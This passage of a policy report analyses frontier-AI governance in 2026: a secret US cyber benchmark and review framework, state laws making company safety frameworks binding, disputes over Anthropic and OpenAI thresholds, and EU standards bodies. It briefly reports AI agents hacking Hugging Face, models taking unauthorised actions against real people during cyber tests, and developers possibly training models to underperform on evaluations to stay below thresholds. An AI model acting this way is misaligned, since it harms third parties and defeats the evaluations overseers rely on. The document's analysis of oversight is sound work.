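Pachocki did not say who would decide whether a model has crossed the limit, whether a change of tokenizer was innocent, or whether developers have reached the milestone that lets them continue. The last decision is the hardest. If developers judge for themselves whether a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring works, they can lift the limit whenever it becomes inconvenient, even if an outsider measures the loss carefully. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone, including the developers, yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

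According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers and to keep supporting outside evaluators who audit developers' efforts. If both companies let the same evaluator measure their pretrained models' loss on the same text, the results would show which company a shared limit would stop first.

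## The unpublished US framework for reviewing frontier models

The US government has begun testing frontier models itself, using a secret benchmark. The system grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a classified benchmark to identify models with dangerous cyber capabilities and a framework under which developers can give the government early access to those models. Officials finished the framework by 1 August and previewed it to selected companies. They had still not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

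### The text of the order

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its "advanced cyber capabilities" reach a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The determination does not depend on training compute, so a developer cannot avoid it by training more efficiently, as it can with a compute threshold. But the definition covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

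The order also directs agencies to design "a voluntary framework with AI developers". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model counts as covered and, if it does, give the government access to it. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the government's access period is up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports this correctly, but *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the period as up to 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October, the government's access could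 start on 1 September, 44 days before the public release. The order sets no minimum period for the government's access and does not specify how long the partners' stage lasts.

They also disagree about whether developers have to take part. Gao (2026), in the Chinese news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, says the order requires a 30-day review window but notes that the framework is voluntary in form. The order requires no such window. It calls the framework voluntary, and a separate clause says the section may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. That clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws, and they used one of those powers ten days later.

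On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that took Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, offline worldwide. The details come from *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief by Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for release of the framework. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. On 26 June, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

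The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. That misreads the order, since OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request. But it fairly describes the company's position that summer, because two weeks earlier OpenAI had watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market.

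### Which companies helped to shape the framework

Before the order was issued, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-model developer Reflection AI, on a planned version on 19 May, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. A source told Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, had secured the order's 30-day limit, which was shorter than others wanted, and its voluntary form, when some were pushing for a mandatory one.

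Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as having commented on a draft of the framework, although a White House official said that the administration was talking to "many more". The three companies sent joint feedback, according to a Politico report relayed in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Among other things, they asked to continue A/B testing, in which a developer compares two versions of a model, without government interference. Developers need to run such comparisons, but if they run them on real customers, a broad exemption could let the public use a covered model before anyone had reviewed it.

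Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* seems to contradict this, because its sources said on 4 August that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details. Both accounts can be true if the companies had marked up a draft but had not seen what officials did with their comments.

Under the order, the NSA director sets the threshold for covered models after consulting government officials, and developers appear only as possible recipients of the resulting assessments. The order therefore does not support a report that five companies helped to set the threshold. Other accounts describe three companies being involved in the framework, not the threshold. The NSA may have asked developers for advice informally, but that would be a different and much weaker claim.

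Officials presented the finished text at the White House on 4 August to more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's sources also mention various smaller companies, but *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so they have been working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

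### What is known about its contents

Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about the August briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that the framework defines covered models as closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Another source said that with this definition the government was, in effect, telling companies that they know when they are making a frontier model.

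This definition differs from the one in the order, which has no exemption for open models and relies only on a cyber threshold. An open model could presumably pass the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the framework. The exemption also leaves out the strongest Chinese open models, although a voluntary arrangement with American developers would probably never have covered them. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was never going to be the right tool for such models.

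During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If that is right, the framework covers a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many governance proposals miss. However, officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, so a company could have used a model internally for months before the restrictions began.

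The framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, a gap that became obvious after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. It also does not assign review to a single agency, and outsiders do not know which organisations count as trusted partners.

Protect Democracy sent freedom-of-information requests for the framework's text to four federal bodies on 7 August. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. None of the four had produced a record by 1 September, when the group filed the lawsuit described in Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group argued that the matter was urgent partly because California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

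### Does secrecy favour the companies that have read it?

On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy non-profit, and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signers included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They argued, among other things, that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Stan (2026) reports the same complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

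The advantage would be mostly in planning. A company that learned about the high-security environment in August could build one before its next model was ready. A company that found out only when it applied might need another two months, and would have to postpone its launch or skip the review. Some would skip it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes industry concern that companies outside the briefings will not opt in because they know too little about the framework. Customers might then prefer a competitor's model that the government had examined.

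But the companies left out mostly do not face the review. Axios's sources expected many developers with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, and open models are exempt. In Stigler's trucking example, the weight limits burdened the railways' competitors. Here the companies that read the rules are the ones expected to hand over their models and wait, so the framework does not fit the usual form of entry-barrier capture well.

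Nolan notes that exempting open models could help their developers catch up, because they face fewer obstacles, or hurt them, if buyers come to want "government-approved" closed models. Some companies that work with open models do not know whether they could submit one voluntarily. The exemption may not last. Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering adding open models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. A small developer could then become subject to rules that it had never read, but that its largest competitors had commented on.

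Some open-model developers are insiders, though. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have campaigned together against early restrictions on open models, arguing that these models increase competition and help defend against cyberattacks. All three attended the August meeting, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. The timing alone doesn't prove that he influenced the framework. But the exemption suits these companies, so if anyone lobbied successfully over the framework's scope, it is at least as likely to have been them as the closed-model developers.

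Access to the framework is also less of an advantage when its main terms are undefined. Vague terms give discretion to the officials who apply them, which helps companies the administration favors more than large companies in general. Anthropic is one of the largest developers, yet the government forced its models off the market in June and has been fighting in court to designate it a "supply chain risk". Adam Thierer of R Street expects something "arbitrary and burdensome". The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's. Both are describing government power over the industry, which secrecy also makes easier to abuse.

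Outsiders would need the draft, the companies' edits and the final text to apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The case for capture would be strong if the draft required public incident reports and the companies deleted that requirement, but if the draft never mentioned them, officials simply left a gap. All three documents are secret, so outsiders currently can't tell whether capture occurred.

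### Which parts need to be secret

The government has said little about its reasons, but Mitchell's sources heard two: national security and the fact that the document will keep changing. An official also told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Officials had only 60 days, and much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies that make them, which helps explain why the government worked so closely with a few companies. The companies have their own interest in confidentiality because they are handing over unreleased products, and the order promises to protect their intellectual property.

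These reasons apply with very different force to the test items, the method, the threshold and the framework.

Keeping the test's actual hacking tasks secret is justified. Campus Technology points out that detailed tasks could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer that knew the tasks could also train its model to fail them and stay below the threshold, a problem that a shared limit on pretraining loss would also face. This is a reason to keep the tasks from the large developers as well as the public.

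The testing method is easier to share than the tasks themselves. Officials could say which broad skills they test, whether the model has internet access, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards are switched on, without revealing a task. Britain's AI Security Institute has done something like this. Nolan reports that it disclosed that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests in July, after the institute had given them internet access and turned off some safeguards. Readers can learn a good deal about a test from such facts, which are of very little use to attackers. Some details, such as which real power station a task imitates, would still have to stay secret.

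The threshold is the hardest of the four. Axios reads the order as classifying the threshold, while Protect Democracy reads it as classifying only the benchmarking. The wording is ambiguous because the order directs officials to develop "a classified benchmarking process" and to determine the threshold, but does not specify whether determining the threshold is part of that process. Suppose a model is covered if it completes 12 of 20 secret tasks. Knowing the threshold would hardly help an attacker who has never seen the tasks, but it might help a developer that had built a good imitation of the test and could train its model to complete only 11.

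That risk is small, but officials can change a secret threshold without anyone noticing. If one company's model completed 13 tasks and officials then raised the threshold to 14, neither its competitors nor Congress could tell. A reasonable compromise would be to describe the threshold publicly in words, such as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and to publish the date of every change. Congressional committees could see the exact number.

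Scarce expertise is a poor reason to keep the benchmark secret, because the government did not have to rely on developers for that expertise. The NSA employs many hacking experts, has a large budget and does not sell AI models, so it is close to an independent test builder. It still needs developers to give it their models, but it can write and score the tasks itself, which counts against the claim that only developers can design a serious test.

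The benchmark has no outside check. Outside researchers could work out that ventilation holes defeated the cigarette test because its settings were public. If the NSA's tasks miss an important kind of attack, only the NSA and perhaps a few companies could notice. The order allows officials to share assessments with "researchers" as well as developers, so they could let a few independent experts with security clearances review the test without publishing any of it.

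The security argument for keeping the framework unpublished is weak. The order does not classify it, and officials showed it to more than ten companies. According to Semafor, they also planned a public event to promote it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". The coalition similarly accepts that the government may have to withhold some portions. A published version could omit how reviewers secure a model and still state who reviews it, for how long, on what terms, and how a company can apply.

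Speed may explain why officials consulted three companies in July instead of holding a public comment period, which would have taken months, but not why the text was still secret in October. If the document keeps changing, officials can publish dated versions, as software companies do. If expertise is scarce, publishing the text would let university researchers and smaller developers point out mistakes for free.

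In Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation. Basel II supports the comparison, because the German study could calculate how much capital the banks had saved only because the Basel Committee had published its formula.

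### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House added another voluntary instrument, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. It has six signers and sets out four layers of controls and auditing. The accord has no penalties for breaking its promises, though a signer that did so would risk its reputation and its relations with the government. After the events of June, bad relations with the government are a real threat to a developer. But that threat is a poor substitute for a penalty, because officials can punish a company that kept its promises or spare one that broke them.

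The accord also leaves terms undefined. Whoever defines them will decide much of what the signers have promised, and the companies have a head start. If the signers adopted the limits on pretraining loss that Altman has linked to the accord, a measure that one company used to track its own models could become part of an agreement with the White House without the public comment that a federal regulation normally requires. Similarly, the value of the audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.

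## Company safety frameworks in US state laws

The White House accord leaves its terms undefined, while California, New York and Illinois require each large developer to write its own definitions and follow them. Developers do this in a safety framework, a document in which a company names the capabilities it treats as dangerous and says what it will do when a model has them. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, before the three states made them compulsory.

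### From company policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company defined levels of capability, listed the safeguards required at each level, and committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, an outside organization, with first proposing such policies, but the companies wrote the content.

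OpenAI (2023) followed three months later with its Preparedness Framework, and the companies kept borrowing from each other. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), credits both Anthropic and Meta in its footnotes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had published theirs when METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

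Legislators therefore had a ready-made form to work with in 2025. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, sponsored California's SB 53, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI did not support it until after Governor Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will both take effect in January 2027.

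### What the laws require

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using its models internally. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses.

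A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue to collect it (California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act also uses California's revenue threshold of $500 million, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, and gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's law is similar but adds yearly outside audits from 2028.

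California's legislators defined catastrophic risk themselves, as the risk of a single incident on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's voluntary framework had defined "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the document OpenAI wrote to comply with the law uses the state's lower figures. The law leaves companies to decide which models could cause an incident of that size.

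### The choices left to the company

SB 53 requires developers to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so two companies can comply with quite different thresholds. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI set its highest threshold for AI self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the pace of progress. The baselines differ, but a developer whose progress had sped up threefold could easily exceed Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's.

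The company also chooses the test and decides when it applies, so even a numerical threshold may not constrain it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, which xAI already had in at least one case. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on the subject, describes that case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

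The company also decides how to respond. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to "halt further development" at a critical threshold, but the halt ends once OpenAI itself has specified adequate safeguards.

A company can change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, a company could relax a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 10 March and publish the change and its justification on 31 March.

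Amendments can make a framework stricter too. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 as its Astra model approached the critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and that the company's new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold and would need stronger safeguards for release. Rewriting a rule just as a model is about to trigger it looks suspicious, but OpenAI had also just learned from its agents' attack on Hugging Face that the old rules were inadequate.

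### Two documents instead of one

The frameworks that companies have filed under SB 53 are mostly separate documents from their better-known safety frameworks. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May.

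Companies have sensible reasons for keeping their voluntary safety document separate from the one the law requires. Legal definitions differ from their own, and a research team may want to revise its thresholds without consulting lawyers. But SB 53 also gives them an incentive to do so, because it penalises a company for breaking a specific promise but not for making a vague one. Every detail in the legal document therefore increases the company's risk of a penalty. SB 53 still applies to the voluntary document in part, because it bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

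### Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

One threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy concerns AI that can do AI research or greatly speed it up. It matters because such a model could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic has repeatedly changed the wording, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and its list of updates (Anthropic, 2026).

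| Date | What the threshold covered |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically speeding up the rate of scaling |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, clarified to mean progress in AI capabilities and not in researchers' productivity |
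| July 2026 | The same, clarified to exclude a steady or slowing pace that AI is propping up |

Under the July version, Anthropic would meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

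Doubling means getting two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, so doubled progress is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The pace must also be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Suppose the fastest earlier rate was 15 points a year on some capability index, and a chip shortage would have cut progress to 8 points without AI. If AI raises it to 16, progress is twice what it would have been but only slightly faster than before, so the threshold is not met.

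Anthropic makes that exclusion because it wants to catch runaway acceleration, not a steady pace. This position is coherent, but a critic could answer that a company that depends on AI for half its research progress has already changed in ways that matter for safety, whatever its overall rate of progress.

The February change is harder to assess. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the company's rewritten policy no longer contained that threshold. Crossing it would have required a written case on the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, and the new policy still covers that risk in regular reports. However, Anthropic removed the threshold when it was about to become inconvenient, and did not need any outside body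 to agree.

### The determination of November 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

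In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report published with the model and dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Allowing for expectations also makes sense, because by the time benchmarks show a faster trend, the research behind it is months old.

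But the distinction matters because the policy requires an outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, the requirement arguably does not apply yet. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". It later postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks, though its policy does not automatically require a pause at this point.

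Outsiders could check very little of this. In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated from the report's figures that the factor was 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two, and probably no one can measure AI progress that precisely. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The November determination is even harder to examine because it depends on forecasts, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

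Anthropic narrowed the definition in July, but there is little sign that it did so to avoid a finding, since it announced in November that it had met the narrower version. The announcement could also benefit Anthropic, because investors may like to hear that a company's AI is accelerating its research. Two days later, Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of the determination from a document that securities law requires, under rules that AI developers did not write.

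### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cyber capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI could not be sure the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

For a model at that level, OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) before "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken a framework that California law now required it to follow. Five days after the release, Nolan (2026) reported the complaint in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

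OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

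The framework's wording supports the critics' reading, though not overwhelmingly. A table lists the risk for each threshold in one column and the safeguards in another. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the risk column, as part of the explanation of why a model that can hack might escape its developer's controls. The safeguards column contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading is possible if the safeguard exists only to address that risk, but an ordinary reader would not assume so.

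It is also unclear whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and had relied on substitutes, backed by the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. According to OpenAI's system card, government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making discoveries after tens of hours of work on difficult hacking tasks. Human experts were running those tests, so this does not prove that the model could have managed without direction. But it is odd to treat the inability to rule out a capability as decisive for hacking and not for autonomy.

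The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The same complaint would be harder to make under OpenAI's newer compliance document, which describes a cyber tier in almost the same words as the old threshold but attaches no list of safeguards to it.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

In the same month, Anthropic removed the central promise of its original policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and no longer promised to meet the industry-wide standard by itself.

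Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the developer that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

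Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, gave another reason. According to Gallagher, he wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. This is a serious objection to any framework that a company applies to itself, because harsher consequences for crossing a threshold give the company a stronger incentive to find that a model hasn't crossed it. German banks faced a milder version of this incentive when a higher estimate of default risk meant holding more capital. Softening the consequences, as Anthropic did, is one remedy, and having someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold is another.

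Anthropic replaced the promise with two conditional ones. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every rival in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will match them or wait. Both conditions depend on Anthropic's judgement of its rivals, and it says it will often know too little about them. The new policy also added regular risk reports and gave more say over outside reviews to a trust set up to oversee the company, so it is not weaker in every respect.

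*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the update, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if others did not make similar commitments. Under SB 53, even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, the company could still have deleted the pause and published a justification within 30 days.

### Entry barriers and weak duties

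The laws do little to keep rivals out, because the heavier duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million (California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. If the heavier duties cost $2 million a year, as in the earlier audit example, a company just above the threshold would spend about 0.4 percent of its revenue on them.

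Because developers write their own frameworks, newcomers also don't have to adopt an established company's tests. The one way incumbents could influence other companies' frameworks is through the requirement that each framework describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", since the largest companies are well placed to decide what the consensus is.

The other kind of capture, in which rules are too weak to bind anyone, fits better. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue at the time at nearly $20 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation was less than half an hour of sales. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summarised the duty as adopting a plan of your choice, changing it as needed and not lying about it. The Hugging Face hack did not trigger the law.

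Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires more than a weak law. The dropped audit requirement is some evidence that pressure from opponents weakened SB 53. But advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and it probably could not have passed without building on existing frameworks. The law is also better than no law, since without it OpenAI could have dismissed the Codex complaint as a dispute over a voluntary document. At worst, SB 53 is a case of what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture.

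The companies' later lobbying is also mixed. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework based on the three state laws (Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). This would turn a light duty that OpenAI already meets into the national rule. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, which would have covered its own July incident.

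### Could legislators have written the tests?

The best defence of the laws is that nobody could have specified good tests in advance. Dean Ball, who also argued for regulating companies instead of models, considers it a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the right standards. The companies' records support this. Anthropic stopped committing to predetermined tests in 2024 because its most accurate ones kept changing. OpenAI revised or expanded its cyber tests at least four times between April 2025 and February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than the previous model on OpenAI's set of professional hacking puzzles, and OpenAI treated it as dangerous because of other tests, so a statute based on those puzzles would have missed the change.

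This is a good argument against writing tests into a statute, but it does not justify leaving them to the companies. Gallagher points to American accounting rules, which a specialist non-profit writes under a federal regulator's supervision. This arrangement means that legislators do not need to understand depreciation and companies do not write their own standards. But no equivalent body existed for AI in 2025, and creating one would have taken years.

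Defenders also argue that publication lets outsiders catch breaches. The Midas Project did so within days using only OpenAI's own documents, but only because OpenAI had publicly rated the model High. If the company had quietly decided that the model fell just short of High, there would have been no mismatch to notice. Publication therefore offers much less protection against a company that consistently judges itself too leniently than against one that contradicts itself.

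California could have reduced the problem without specifying any tests. It could have required companies to publish any weakening of a framework 30 days before relying on it, instead of up to 30 days afterwards. It could also have required them to resolve ambiguous wording before a release, rather than in the report that accompanies it. Emergencies would need an exception, and a company could still write a vague framework from the start. The state's yearly review of the law's scope will not address vague frameworks, because the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* does not extend the review to what frameworks must contain. California's November review recommended state-set baseline standards, which would address them.

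## The EU code of practice and technical standards for AI

The three American states let each large developer write its own definitions, while the European Union's AI Act relies more on shared documents that spell out what the law requires. For "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, a committee called JTC 21 drafts harmonised standards. For general-purpose models, 13 experts appointed by the European Commission drafted a code of practice. AI companies influenced both. Their employees sit on JTC 21 and help write the standards, whereas the experts consulted companies but wrote the code themselves.

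### What a company gains by following each document

The Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to reduce the risk to applicants' rights to an "acceptable" level, but does not specify how much bias is acceptable or how to measure it. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details. Once the Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat the company as complying with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess themselves, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. For many products, no outsider will check before they go on sale whether the company applied the standard properly.

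The code of practice offers a smaller benefit. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but no presumption of conformity. A developer can also ignore the code and show another way that it complies with the Act.

The EU has used harmonised standards since 1985 for products such as toys and medical devices. The AI Act is the first law to use them to protect fundamental rights. How often hiring software may wrongly reject women is partly a political question, unlike whether a toy catches fire, which engineers can settle. The argument from expertise is weaker here because knowing how a system works does not qualify anyone to decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

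### Who sits on JTC 21

Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up the committee JTC 21 in 2021. They do not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as taking part. It found 143 people, including a few from other sources such as conference pages.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
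| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the count missed 57 people, and companies and consultancies together could have made up anywhere from 39 to 68 percent of members, depending on who those people were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants sell their knowledge of standards and so have a reason to advertise it.

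The European Commission has given conflicting accounts of the membership. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry was in the majority. Thirteen months later, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire whose results are on an internal platform that requires a login.

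The two accounts may differ because the questionnaire counted consultants as independents. Without consultants, companies make up only 38 percent even in Corporate Europe Observatory's figures. But a consultant may be working for a technology company, and members do not have to declare their clients publicly. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without a list of who employs or pays each member.

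### Why attendance favours large companies

Working groups of experts draft the standards and try to reach consensus. A finished draft goes out for public comment, and then national standards bodies vote on it. A national committee sets each body's position, and a company can usually join that committee by paying a membership fee.

A multinational with offices in ten countries can join ten national committees, while a small German company can join only the German one. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had heard people from seven countries voice similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". In a process that runs on consensus, this can make one company's view look like broad agreement.

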